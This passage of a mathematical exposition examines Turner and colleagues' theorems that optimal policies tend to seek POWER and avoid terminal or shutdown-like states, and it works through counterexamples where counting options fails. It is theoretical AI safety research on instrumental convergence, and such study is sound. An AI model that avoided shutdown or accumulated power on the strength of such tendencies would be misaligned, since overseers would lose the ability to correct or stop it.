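- No non-dominated RSD outside the two sets shares a state with any RSD inside them.

Then, for most reward distributions,

$$P(\text{some average-optimal policy ends up in } D)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;P(\text{some average-optimal policy ends up in } D')$$

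If *D* also has an RSD outside the copy that is non-dominated among all RSDs available from *s*, the reverse statement is false. The second condition has the same purpose as the condition on other actions in Proposition 6.9. If a loop outside the two sets shared a state with one of them, swapping rewards could make that loop the best of all.

The theorem doesn't determine which action the agent takes first, because it places no condition on the route. Turner and colleagues warn that the agent may be able to reach the same loops in several ways. The first action is predictable at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of RSDs and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set tends to be optimal for average reward and tends to seek more POWER. The authors expect such forks to be fairly common where actions are irreversible, and they expect regular environments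 to contain such copies. For instance, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its RSDs divide into three similar sets, one for each room.

Corollary 6.14 assumes much less, only that the agent can be sure of reaching either of two different 1-cycles and staying there. Call one of them *X*. For most reward distributions, average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in some RSD other than *X* as in *X*. If there is a third such 1-cycle, the reverse is false. The corollary follows from Theorem 6.13 when *D′* contains only *X* and *D* contains all other RSDs. Swapping *X* with the other 1-cycle provides the copy, and the condition on outside RSDs holds because none are left over.

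The conclusion is correspondingly modest, since it compares one destination with all the others combined. If a robot can idle at the centre of a room, that spot is a 1-cycle. By the corollary, robots that maximise average reward tend not to stop there for good, but they may still pass through it. An agent can't pass through a terminal state, so if it tends to end up elsewhere, it tends to avoid the terminal state altogether.

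Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but replacing its score with arbitrary rewards. Pac-Man has a ghost on his left, so going left leads straight to a "game over" state. Other directions lead to thousands of RSDs that he can't reach by going left. For most reward functions, then, going left isn't optimal for average reward.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) describe this result more carefully in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, writing that for most reward functions, some optimal policy avoids immediate death in order to reach a future terminal state. That later state can be another death, so the result doesn't imply that Pac-Man tends to survive. Each "game over" screen shows the final position of everything in the maze, so deaths in different positions are different terminal states.

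These results are for γ = 1 exactly. POWER changes continuously with γ, so a strict difference in POWER at γ = 1 also holds when γ is close enough to 1. For optimality probability, Turner and colleagues leave the connection between average reward and γ near 1 to future work.

### How large the majority is

A guarantee of at least half seems weak for Pac-Man, where the comparison is between one destination and thousands. Turner and colleagues themselves asked whether a million suitable involutions would produce a stronger tendency than one.

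Turner's forum post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* works out the smallest interesting case, the earlier choice between candy and waiting for chocolate or a hug, for an agent that cares only about which of the three it ends up with. For any reward function that makes candy strictly best, there are two useful swaps, candy with chocolate and candy with the hug. Both make waiting strictly best. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, which Turner and Tadepalli use in a Pac-Man version of the example, the orbit has six members:

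| Candy is best (candy, chocolate, hug) | After swapping candy and chocolate | After swapping candy and hug |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

The four assignments on the right are all different, so waiting is optimal in four assignments and candy in two. Ties cannot lower the share of assignments in which waiting is optimal. For example, with rewards of 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has three members. Waiting is the only optimal choice in one and ties with candy in the other two, so it is optimal in all three.

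Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version. Suppose that a set *B* of options contains *n* copies of a set *A*. This means that there are *n* involutions, each of which turns *A* into a different part of *B* and leaves the other copies as they were. The last requirement stops anyone from counting the same copy twice. Each involution must also leave the full set of available options unchanged, which rules out interference from options outside *A* and *B*. Every reward function that favours *A* then has *n* partners that favour *B*, and no two functions that favour *A* share a partner. In every orbit, at least *n* times as many members favour *B* as favour *A*, so *B* does at least as well as *A* in at least

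$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of each orbit. With *n* = 1 this is the earlier guarantee of one half. The same counting works for several decision rules other than optimal choice.

If Pac-Man can die at once or reach any of 1,000 other terminal states, immediate death is strictly best for at most one in 1,001 members of any orbit. The forum post points out that this result can cover many decisions, although, like the rest of the theory, it is about one decision in one place. If the immediate-death states are strictly worse than the best outcome for 99.99% of variants, then avoiding them is optimal for those same variants wherever the agent can still reach that better outcome.

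Turner and Tadepalli say that their appendix proves the 2021 paper's conjecture about sizes. In their example, the agent has 500 options on the right for every one on the left, and the reward functions that favour right outnumber those that favour left by at least 500 to 1. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents these lower bounds as showing that power-seeking becomes more widespread as the power at stake increases.

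The forum post also makes a stronger conjecture, which Turner calls the fractional scaling law. If staying alive gives the agent *n* options and dying gives it *m*, then staying alive should be optimal in at least *n*/(*n* + *m*) of each orbit. In his example, staying alive gives 51 terminal states and dying gives 2. Only 25 whole copies of the 2-state set fit into the 51, which guarantees 25/26, or 96.15%. The conjecture would raise this to 51/53, or 96.23%. The gain is larger when the numbers are close. With 3 states against 2, only one copy fits, so the guarantee is 1/2, and the conjecture would raise it to 3/5.

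It is unclear whether anyone has published a general proof of the fractional law. Turner and Tadepalli's definition of *n* copies requires *n* to be a whole number. When they apply their results to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they compare the screens an agent can reach by leaving the first room with those it can reach by staying, and round the ratio down.

For terminal states and average reward, though, the conjecture has a short proof, which isn't from any of these works. If we start with any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle only the rewards of the *n* + *m* terminal states, a single highest reward lands among the *n* in exactly *n*/(*n* + *m*) of the shuffles, as in the IID case. If several rewards are tied for highest, at least one lands among the *n* in at least that share of the shuffles. The orbit divides into groups of this kind, so the same bound holds for the whole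 orbit. This extends the formula for two junctions beyond IID rewards. The same proof works when each option is a block of several states, as long as the blocks are separate and identical and no other option uses their states.

### When a theorem doesn't apply

The theorems give sufficient conditions, so the conclusion may still be true when a condition fails. Only a separate argument or calculation can settle it. Corridors provide one example where the conclusion holds anyway and one where it doesn't, and neither example is from the paper.

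Suppose that one move leads into a corridor of two states that ends in a terminal state, and the other leads to a junction with two terminal states. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply, because the agent can reach a terminal state sooner through the junction. But in every orbit, at any γ, the junction is still optimal for at least as many reward functions as the corridor. Swap the rewards of the first corridor state and the junction, and swap those of the other two states on the corridor side with those of the junction's two terminal states. After the first step, the agent gets a weighted average of two rewards in the corridor, while at the junction it can choose the larger of two, which is never less than their weighted average. So if the corridor was better before the swap, the junction is better afterwards, and the pairing argument works even though the junction side doesn't contain an exact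 copy of the corridor.

With a corridor of ten states, the claim about most reward functions is false. There are now fifteen states, counting the start. The reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest form an orbit of fifteen. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, moving to the corridor is better when the rewarded state is one of its ten states or the terminal state at its end. Moving to the junction is better when the rewarded state is the junction itself or one of its two terminal states. The corridor is therefore better for eleven of the fifteen reward functions and the junction for three, with a tie when the start is rewarded.

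Yet under uniform IID rewards, the same corridor had at most an even chance of being optimal at any γ. The conclusion can therefore be true for one common distribution and false for most members of another orbit. At γ = 1, Theorem 6.13 applies and the two agree again. The junction does better under two of the orbit's fifteen members, the corridor does better under one, and the other twelve are ties.

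## Counterexamples: when the options overlap or lie on a detour

In the worlds so far, each final destination could be reached through only one of the actions. In many real choices the options overlap. For example, someone who turns down a job today may still be able to take it next year. When two actions lead to some of the same destinations, the action that leaves more destinations open can be less likely to be optimal.

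### College or trade school

Turner's forum post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* contains an example he credits to Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper. A person can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. College remains possible after trade school, so trade school leaves three careers open and college leaves two. For a far-sighted agent with uniform IID career rewards, trade school has POWER 3/4 and college has 2/3.

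Yet if each career is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best career requires college that often and trade school would only delay it. Turner concludes that the power of a state isn't enough to predict whether optimal policies go there, because that also depends on where the agent starts. An agent that has finished trade school has more careers to choose from, but one that hasn't enrolled can usually reach the best career sooner by skipping it.

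The figure of 2/3 assumes that the schools themselves don't affect the choice. Suppose instead that the schools have IID rewards too, that the agent can't stay in either of them, and that the careers are terminal states. (The post doesn't include this variation.) Let *T* and *C* be the rewards of trade school and college, and *m* the reward of the best career. If that career requires college, going there directly earns more than going through trade school by

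$$\gamma(C-T)+\gamma^2(m-C)$$

As γ approaches 1, this difference approaches *m* − *T*. College's own reward drops out because the agent collects it once on either route. The detour is worthwhile whenever one step in trade school gives more reward than one step in the best career. So college is the better first move only if the highest of four rewards, those of the three careers and trade school, belongs to one of the two college careers. This has probability 2/4, so the two schools are equally likely to be optimal. Making the agent more patient doesn't change this, because delaying a permanent reward by one step loses only one step of that reward.

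At γ = 1 exactly, with average reward, the detour costs nothing. Some optimal policy then begins with trade school whatever the rewards are. The same story therefore has three different answers:

| Assumptions | College is optimal | Trade school is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| γ near 1, both schools have reward 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| γ near 1, both schools have IID rewards | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average reward | 2/3 | 1 |

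The last row adds up to more than 1 because a tie counts for both actions. The shorthand about options gives the right ranking in that row, but only because average reward ignores delays. For an agent that cares even slightly about delay, the advantage disappears or reverses.

### More POWER, but less often optimal

Turner and colleagues prove in an appendix (Proposition B.1) that an action can seek more POWER than another yet be less likely to be optimal. Their proof is a single example with uniform IID rewards and γ = 1, where the optimality of actions is defined in the limit as γ approaches 1. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

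These numbers come from a world with four states, s₁ to s₄. The agent starts in s₁ and can go to s₂ or s₃. It can also go from s₂ to s₃ and from s₃ to s₄. It can stay in any state except s₁.

This world is almost the same as the one with the Hall and the Cellar, except that the agent can now go from the Cellar up to the Library. (The way back from the Garden to the Library doesn't affect the choice.) After going down, the agent can still reach all three rooms, and the Cellar's POWER for a far-sighted agent rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

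Unlocking the door does not change which action is optimal in the Hall, for any reward function and any γ below 1. Let *c* be the Cellar's reward and *w* the weighted average reward from going up at once. An agent that goes down and then up gets *c* for one step and *w* from then on, which is better than going straight up only if *c* is larger than *w*. But in that case, staying in the Cellar is better still. So down is still optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/6.

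The POWER of the unlocked Cellar is the average of the larger of *c* and *w*. For a given *w*, that average is (1 + *w*²)/2, and the average of *w*² is 1/3 + γ/12 + γ²/12, so:

$$\text{POWER}(\text{Cellar},\gamma)=\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{24}$$

The Library's POWER is 2/3 at every γ. So at every γ above 0, down seeks more POWER than up but is less likely to be optimal.

At γ = 0.99, going down is worse than going up in most draws but better on average, because its gains are much larger than its losses. Going down is better in about a third of draws. In those draws the agent stays in the Cellar forever, and its total reward is about 25 higher on average than if it had gone up. In the other two thirds, going down is worse by only about 0.37 on average, because the agent can correct its mistake one step later.

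Proposition B.4 extends the result from one distribution to the claims about "most" distributions. Everything worth doing in the long run from s₃ is also possible from s₂, so Proposition 6.12 implies that s₂ has at least as much POWER for most bounded distributions. But the same claim about optimality fails. An IID distribution is the only member of its orbit, so the move to s₂ would have to be at least as likely to be optimal under every bounded IID distribution, and under uniform IID rewards it is optimal less often. The version with the Cellar gives a stronger conclusion. Unlocking the door changes no optimal choice, so the earlier result for the locked Cellar still holds, and there is no orbit in which down is more likely to be optimal than the alternative for more than half of the distributions.

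The reversal can be extreme. If the Library opened directly onto 98 other rooms where the agent could stay, going down would leave 100 rooms open and going up would leave 99. A far-sighted agent would still go down only when the Cellar was the best of the 100 rooms, which has probability 1/100. The difference in POWER would be tiny, though, with 100/101 after going down and 99/100 after going up.

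### Moves that the agent can undo

In the next example, from online discussion of the theorems, the agent can return to its starting state, S. From S, it can stay there or go to Z or A.

| State | Where the agent can be one step later |
|---|---|
| Z | Z or S |
| S (start) | S, Z or A |
| A | A or B |
| B | B |

The agent can still reach all four states after going to Z, but only A and B after going to A. Under uniform rewards with γ near 1, Z therefore has POWER 4/5 and A has POWER 2/3.

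Under continuous IID rewards, each of the four states is the best with probability 1/4. If S is the best, the agent stays. If Z is the best, it goes to Z. If either A or B is the best, it goes to A, because visiting Z first would cost two steps in states with lower rewards. As γ approaches 1, the optimality probabilities are:

$$P(\text{A})=\tfrac12,\qquad P(\text{Z})=\tfrac14,\qquad P(\text{stay})=\tfrac14$$

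This seems at first to contradict the pairing argument. If we swap A with Z and B with S, "stay in A or go on to B" becomes "stay in Z or go back to S", and both of those moves are available from Z. Z also has other options, so the argument seems to imply that Z should be optimal at least as often as A.

The exact wording of Proposition 6.9 rules this out, because it compares policies, and a policy that goes from S to Z must do so again whenever it returns to S. It can stay in Z or alternate between Z and S, but it can't return to S and stay there. A policy that goes to A can continue to B and stay there. No swap turns that into either of the two possibilities after Z, so the copy that the map suggests doesn't exist. The proposition's condition on other actions also fails, because a policy can also stay in S.

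Returning to S also gives the agent the same choice again. The options still available after Z are the ones the agent already had, and it must eventually go to A to use half of them.

Reversible moves often cause this problem because they barely change POWER. Turner and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.5 that if the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An irreversible move that gives up a good place to stay lowers POWER by an amount that doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1. An agent that always chose the most POWER would therefore tend to avoid commitment, even though most goals require it at some point.

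The same discussion gives another example, a one-way street with five parking places. A driver can park in any of them for good or drive on to the next, but can't turn round. At γ near 1, the first place has POWER 5/6, the second has 4/5, and POWER keeps falling to 1/2 at the last. Yet parking in the first place is optimal with probability only 1/5. For a driver who has reached the second place, parking there is optimal with probability 1/4. This probability rises to 1/3 at the third place and 1/2 at the fourth.

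If the last place represents shutdown, the driver will avoid ending up there with probability 4/5, as Theorem 6.13 predicts. But the driver will probably start by moving towards it, which means giving up POWER.

### Why the sets of options must be separate

These examples don't contradict Theorem 6.13, because the theorem is about where the agent ends up. In the example with the unlocked Cellar, the agent can end up in any of the three rooms after going down, but only in the Library or the Garden after going up. The theorem's conditions hold because the larger set contains the smaller one and the permitted swaps include leaving every state in place. The agent is therefore at least as likely to end up in one of the three rooms as in the Library or the Garden, but this gives no information about its first move.

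The result about destinations extends to actions only if the two actions lead to disjoint sets of options (sets with no member in common). Critics in the online discussion objected that informal versions of the result omit this requirement. Turner and colleagues include it in their rule about forks. Without it, the rule would apply to the unlocked Cellar, and its prediction would be wrong for γ near 1.

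Overlap can also produce a tie instead of reversing the prediction. For example, a robot that leaves a vase alone now can still break it later. In the simplest model, which isn't in the paper, the robot's first move either leaves the vase intact or breaks it for good. If the vase is intact, the robot can keep it that way or break it at any later step. The only two states after the start are "intact" and "broken", and their rewards are IID. Leaving the vase alone keeps two states open instead of one, but each first move is optimal with probability 1/2 at every discount rate, because the robot should break the vase immediately if the broken state has the higher reward.

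Proposition 6.9 applies here and correctly implies that leaving the vase alone is at least as likely to be optimal as breaking it. Its stricter conclusion, that leaving the vase alone is more likely to be optimal, doesn't follow because the extra option, waiting and then breaking the vase, is dominated.

The answer changes in a slightly larger room, where the robot takes two steps to cross and then stays at the far side. It can break the vase on either step, and the rewards are IID across combinations of the robot's position and the vase's condition. For γ near 1, ending with an intact vase is optimal half of the time, which rules out breaking it on the first step. The other half of the time, ending with a broken vase is optimal, and the robot can break it on either step. The better step depends on which halfway state has the higher reward, so each step is better half of the time. Breaking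 the vase immediately is therefore optimal with probability 1/4, although the vase ends up broken with probability 1/2. Optimal policies can thus tend not to break the vase immediately without tending to preserve it.

### Several choices in a row

Shared destinations also affect sequences of choices. Suppose an agent can stop in a terminal state or go on, and going on leads to the same kind of choice again. If it goes on twice, it can choose between two further terminal states. What is the probability that going on both times is optimal for a far-sighted agent?

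If the two stops are different states, there are four terminal states in all and two of them require going on twice, so the answer is 1/2. Treating the choices one at a time gives the same result. Three of the four terminal states lie beyond the first choice, and two of those three lie beyond the second:

$$\frac34\times\frac23=\frac12$$

If both stops lead to the same state, such as "death", there are only three terminal states and the answer is 2/3. Multiplying the same two fractions would count death twice.

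The first choice also shows how average reward differs from γ near 1. With average reward and a shared death state, going on is always optimal the first time, because the agent can still die later. For γ near 1, dying immediately is better if death has a higher reward than the other two terminal states and the state in between. With IID rewards, this happens with probability 1/4, so going on is optimal with probability 3/4.

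The gap between shared and separate stops grows with the number of choices. With *k* chances to stop and *n* terminal states beyond the last one, the probability that the agent should go on every time is

$$\frac{n}{n+k}\ \text{ if the stops are all different},\qquad \frac{n}{n+1}\ \text{ if they are the same state}$$

With two states at the end and ten chances to stop, this gives 1/6 if each stop leads to its own stopped state and 2/3 if all ten lead to the same one. In the shared case, adding more chances to stop doesn't change the result, because they add no new destination.

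### Counting each destination once

A better count is possible when the agent can stay in every state it can reach. Suppose also that actions are deterministic, rewards are IID and continuous, and γ approaches 1. Staying in the best state of a longer loop is then better than going around the loop, so an optimal agent ends up in the reachable state with the highest reward, *m*.

What remains is to find the best route there. A route that passes through states with rewards *r*₁, ..., *r*ₖ delays the agent's arrival by *k* steps. Compared with being at the destination from the first step onwards, the agent loses, in the limit,

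$$(m-r_1)+(m-r_2)+\dots+(m-r_k)$$

Every term is positive because *m* is the highest reward. A route that passes through all the states of another route and some extra ones therefore always loses more. This is why going through the Cellar to the Library is never the best way to reach the Garden.

So each destination should count only in favour of the action that begins the best route to it. If that action is the same whatever the other rewards are, the probability that action *a* is optimal is

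$$P(a\text{ is optimal})=\frac{\text{number of destinations credited to }a}{\text{number of reachable destinations}}$$

The start counts as a destination if the agent can stay there, and it is credited to the action of staying. The credited sets don't overlap, so we can compare them using Theorem 6.13. In the world with Z, S, A and B, the set {A, B} contains a copy of {Z}, so for most reward distributions of any kind, average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in {A, B} as in {Z}.

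The table applies this repaired count to the examples. It includes a version of the school example in which the agent can stay in either school forever, which brings the number of destinations to five. Each pair of numbers gives the value for the first option, then the second, and POWER is for uniform rewards.

| Options | Destinations left open | POWER | Destinations credited | Probability of being optimal |
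|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked Cellar; Library | 3 : 2 | 3/4 : 2/3 | 1 : 2 | 1/3 : 2/3 |
| Z; A (staying in S is a third option) | 4 : 2 | 4/5 : 2/3 | 1 : 2 | 1/4 : 1/2 |
| Park in the first of five places; drive on | 5 : 4 | 5/6 : 4/5 | 1 : 4 | 1/5 : 4/5 |
| Trade school; college, if the agent can stay in either | 5 : 3 | 5/6 : 3/4 | 2 : 3 | 2/5 : 3/5 |
| Leave the vase; break it (one-step room) | 2 : 1 | 2/3 : 1/2 | 1 : 1 | 1/2 : 1/2 |

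In the first four rows, the action that leaves more destinations open is less likely to be optimal.

The repaired count needs an adjustment when two routes to the same destination pass through different states. Suppose one action leads through P to X and the other through Q and then R to X, and the agent can stay in any of these four states. Only the first action leads to P, and only the second leads to Q and R, but both lead to X. The route through P is shorter, but the agent can still lose more reward on it if P's reward is very low and those of Q and R are close to *m*. With uniform rewards, the shorter route is better with probability 5/6 when X is the best state. The first action is therefore optimal with probability 1/4 + 5/24 = 11/24, and the second with probability 13/24. Crediting X entirely to the shorter route would give each action a probability of 1/2.

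The count can also fail if the agent must pass through a state where it can't stay. Such a state is never a destination, so its reward can be higher than *m*. Its term in the sum is then negative, and the agent gains by going out of its way to visit the state. In the original school example, this lowers college's probability from 2/3 to 1/2 once the schools have IID rewards.

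## Counterexamples: when the options are separate but unlike

Counting options can fail to predict what optimal policies do even when two actions lead to separate places and the agent can never go back. When one junction had *n* exits and the other had *m*, the odds were *n* to *m* only because every exit led to a single state where the agent stayed for good. If the options on one side are loops or gambles, or take longer to reach, each may be worth less than an option on the other side, so the side with more options isn't always more likely to be optimal. Except for two of Turner's examples, the worlds below and most of their probabilities don't come from a published source.

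### Loops and lotteries

The eight-state world already contained a loop that was worth less than a place to stay, because the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2. With uniform rewards, Turner and colleagues calculate that R1 has POWER 2/3 at every discount rate. L1 has

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

which falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

Now suppose one action leads to a junction with three exits, each into its own pair of states, and the agent must then alternate between the two states of that pair forever. The other action leads to a junction with two exits, each into a terminal state. Rewards are uniform and IID, and γ is near 1. All three simple counts favour the first junction, with 3 actions against 2, 7 states against 3, and 3 loops against 2 (a terminal state counts as a loop of one state).

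Each loop is worth the average of two uniform draws. The chance *F*(*x*) that such an average falls below *x* is 2*x*² up to *x* = 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − *x*)² from there on, so all three loops fall below *x* with probability *F*(*x*)³. The better of the two terminal rewards has density 2*x*. Therefore:

$$P(\text{terminal side is optimal})=\int_0^1 2x\,F(x)^3\,dx=\frac{1171}{2240}\approx 0.523$$

The junction with the loops nevertheless has more POWER. Its POWER is the average value of the best loop, which is 1 minus the integral of *F*(*x*)³ from 0 to 1. That integral is 0.325, so the POWER is 0.675, compared with 0.667 for the junction with the terminal states. The terminal states are still the better choice in most draws, even though the junction with the loops has more options and more POWER.

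Changing the number of loops shows how far off a prediction based only on the number of options is. The second column gives the probability under that prediction.

| Two-state loops, against two terminal states | Terminal side optimal, by counting | Terminal side optimal, actual | POWER of the loop side (terminal side: 0.667) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.708 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.617 |
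| 3 | 0.400 | 0.523 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.475 | 0.712 |

With four loops the count gives the right ranking again, but the loops win only about 52% of the time instead of two thirds.

Random transitions have the same effect as alternation. If each exit leads with equal probability to one of two new terminal states instead of to a loop, its expected reward is again the average of two draws, and every number above stays the same. The agent could then end up in any of six terminal states on one side and two on the other, but the side with two is still more likely to be optimal.

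Turner's thesis has an even smaller example, for an agent that looks only one step ahead. One action leads to state X, another to Z, and a third to Y or Z with equal probability. Turner notes that when rewards are uniformly distributed, going to X is more likely to be optimal than either alternative. The probabilities are 5/12 for X, 1/3 for Z and 1/4 for the third action, the only one that can lead to more than one state.

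Longer loops make the failure much worse. Suppose one action leads to ten loops of 1,000 states each, the other leads to two terminal states, and γ is so close to 1 that discounting over a thousand steps has little effect. The average of 1,000 uniform draws is almost always within 0.03 of 1/2, and the best of ten such averages is about 0.514. The two terminal states both fall below 0.514 only about 26% of the time, so they are the better choice about 74% of the time, even though the loops contain 10,000 states. Adding loops hardly helps. By Chernoff's bound, the two terminal states would still be the better choice more than half the time against 10¹⁰⁰ such loops.

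POWER gives the right ranking in the large example, 0.514 against 0.667. That example is therefore a counterexample only to counting options, while the example with three short loops is a counterexample to both counting and POWER.

None of this contradicts Theorem 6.13, which applies only when the loops match in form. A better theorem about "most" reward functions couldn't settle the case with three short loops either, because neither side is preferred more often in every orbit. Under uniform IID rewards, whose orbit has one member, the terminal states do better. But when the reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to all others, an agent maximising average reward prefers the loops in six cases, one for each state in the loops, and the terminal side in only two.

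### A delay before the choice

Turner's example, in which the agent chooses between candy now and waiting for chocolate or a hug, closely resembles the world with the Hall and the Cellar, except that the agent can't stay in the waiting state.

Let *c* be candy's reward, *w* the waiting state's, and *b* the better of the rewards for chocolate and the hug. Taking candy yields *c* at every later step. Waiting yields *w* for one step and *b* from then on. After division by the total discount weight, waiting is better when

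$$c<(1-\gamma)\,w+\gamma\,b$$

Under uniform rewards, the probability of this is the average of the right-hand side, (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

That is the same formula as for going up from the Hall, but there Proposition 6.9 guaranteed at least an even chance under every IID distribution. The proposition doesn't cover the candy, because no swap turns "candy from the first step onwards" into something that begins with one step of waiting. The advantage of waiting therefore depends on the reward distribution being uniform, or at least not too lopsided.

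A distribution with rare, extremely large losses reverses it. Let each state's reward be

$$-10^{\,kU}$$

where *U* is a separate uniform draw between 0 and 1 for each state. With *k* = 10, losses range from 1 to ten billion, and every order of magnitude is equally likely. If *k* grows while γ stays fixed somewhere between 0 and 1, any two losses almost always differ by a factor so large that the weights γ and 1 − γ no longer matter. Waiting is then better only if candy's loss is larger than the waiting state's and also larger than the smaller of the other two.

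We can find the probability by ranking the four losses:

- Candy has the largest loss with probability 1/4, and waiting is then always better.
- Candy has the second-largest loss with probability 1/4. Waiting is better if the largest belongs to chocolate or the hug, because the agent can avoid that one, but not if it belongs to the waiting state. The chance of this is 2/3.
- If two or three losses are larger than candy's, they include either the waiting state's or both of the treats', so candy is better.

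Waiting is the better choice with total probability 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. Candy is better with probability 7/12, even though waiting leads to more actions, more states and more terminal states.

At γ = 0.9 and *k* = 10, waiting is optimal with probability below 0.49, so the reversal doesn't require astronomical losses. It can also occur without random rewards. There are 24 ways to assign losses of 1, a thousand, a million and a billion to the four states. At γ = 0.9, candy is better in 14 of them and waiting in 10.

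For any given *k*, the probability that waiting is optimal returns to 2/3 as γ approaches 1. But 1 − γ has to be small compared with 10⁻ᵏ, so that even the largest possible one-step loss in the waiting state is negligible. Rare large gains have the opposite effect from rare large losses. If the rewards are +10ᵏᵁ and *k* is large, waiting is better unless candy has the highest reward of all four states, so it is optimal with probability 3/4. Turner's thesis also includes a theorem that the distribution of state rewards can affect which actions have the greatest optimality probability.

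### Comparing averages and comparing draws

In both of these reversals, the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. The waiting state has more POWER than candy at every discount rate, because the better of two draws is higher on average than a single draw, whatever the distribution. The unlocked Cellar showed the same mismatch with overlapping options, but the options here don't overlap, so the mismatch must have another cause.

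For a given reward function, let *X* be the best weighted average reward that the agent can get after one action and *Y* the best after the other. When γ is near 1, the two measures compare these values as follows:

$$\text{optimality probability: } P(X>Y)\ \text{ against } P(Y>X)$$

$$\text{POWER: } \mathbb{E}[X]\ \text{ against } \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

POWER can therefore favour an action because of a few large differences, even if the other action is better in most draws.

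A smoke alarm is a similar case. In most homes it never goes off for a real fire, and the owner would have been slightly better off without it. It can still be worth its price on average, because the rare fire does so much damage. The chance that a purchase will turn out to have been worthwhile therefore doesn't settle whether it is worth its price on average.

With the three short loops, the loop side is ahead in 47.7% of draws, by an average of 0.245, and the terminal side is ahead in the other 52.3%, by an average of 0.208. The loops therefore have the higher average even though they are ahead less often. Turner and colleagues' comparison with means and medians applies here, since the best loop has the higher mean (0.675 against 0.667) but the better terminal state has the higher median (0.707 against 0.679).

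The difference is larger with the candy. At γ = 0.9 and *k* = 10, the expected loss from waiting is about 18% of the expected loss from taking candy. Someone who had to choose before learning the rewards and wanted to minimise expected loss should therefore wait. But an optimal policy depends on the actual rewards, which favour candy in most draws.

The two comparisons always agree when the larger side contains a copy of the smaller one, rewards are IID and the sides are separate. The larger side is then at least as likely as the smaller one to offer more than any given level of reward, so its average is at least as high and it has at least an even chance of being ahead in a given draw.

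The three loops don't have this advantage at every level. The best loop falls below 1/2 with probability 1/8, compared with 1/4 for the better terminal state. But the best loop exceeds 0.9 only about 6% of the time, compared with 19% for the better terminal state. Averaging two rewards removes many of the very low and very high values, and the high values matter more to an agent that can choose the best of several options.

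A count of options doesn't reflect how widely an option's value varies or when the agent receives it. Three loops count as three options whether they have two states each or a thousand, and two treats count as two options whether they are available now or after a wait. POWER depends on both spread and timing, but only through their effect on the average, and it excludes the reward of the state where the agent lands.

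### One odd transition probability

Random outcomes can also prevent the theorems from applying. A critic in the online discussion gave the example of an action that causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746. Suppose another action leaves many more options open, but none of them involves exactly that probability. Swapping states doesn't change probabilities, so no swap can match the risky action with any of those options. The theorems require such a copy, so they don't apply here, however many more options the other action leaves open.

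The critic concluded that the theorems almost never apply in stochastic environments. Pac-Man is an exception only because of a quirk in the game. The ghosts move at random only when they are blue, and blue ghosts can't kill Pac-Man, so the game is deterministic whenever he is in immediate danger. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of future work that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets of RSDs for later research.

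The conclusion can still hold when the theorem doesn't apply, as with the two-state corridor. Suppose the risky action leads to death with probability 0.7515746 and otherwise to one other terminal state, while the safe action leads to a junction with 1,000 terminal states. For average reward, the risky action has a value equal to a weighted average of two rewards, so the corridor's pairing argument also works here, with the swap exchanging the rewards of the two risky outcomes with those of any two terminal states at the junction.

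The junction's states form 500 separate pairs, so every reward function that makes the risky action better has 500 different partners that make the safe action better. The safe action is therefore optimal for at least 500/501 of the reward functions in every orbit. Under uniform IID rewards, the risky action is better in only about five draws in a million.

Turner's more general answer, in his forum post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets For Optimal Policies*, is that environments that "almost" have the right symmetries should also "almost" obey the theorems. For uniform rewards between 0 and 1, he expects optimality probability to be Lipschitz continuous in the available visit distributions, "in some appropriate sense", so the probability would change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in those distributions. An action that is optimal with very high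 probability in the symmetric environment would then still be so in a slightly irregular one, and the same would have to hold in most orbits. Turner calls this a quick sketch and doesn't present it as a proof.

The lotteries make it possible to test the idea. Suppose one action leads to three exits. Each exit has a target, a terminal state that the agent reaches with probability 1 − ε, but with probability ε it slips into a different terminal state. Each exit has its own pair of states. The other action leads to two ordinary terminal states, which the agent reaches without fail. With no slips, Theorem 6.13 applies and the three exits are better with probability 3/5. With any slip at all, the copy is gone. Under uniform IID rewards and γ near 1, the probabilities are:

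| Probability of slipping (ε) | Does the theorem apply? | Probability that the three exits are optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0.600 |
| 1% | no | 0.596 |
| 10% | no | 0.559 |
| 30% | no | 0.499 |
| 50% | no | 0.477 |

This supports Turner's expectation. A 1% slip removes the symmetry completely but changes the probability by less than half a percentage point. The larger number of options remains the better predictor until the slip reaches about 30%, and at 50% the exits become the fair lotteries described earlier.

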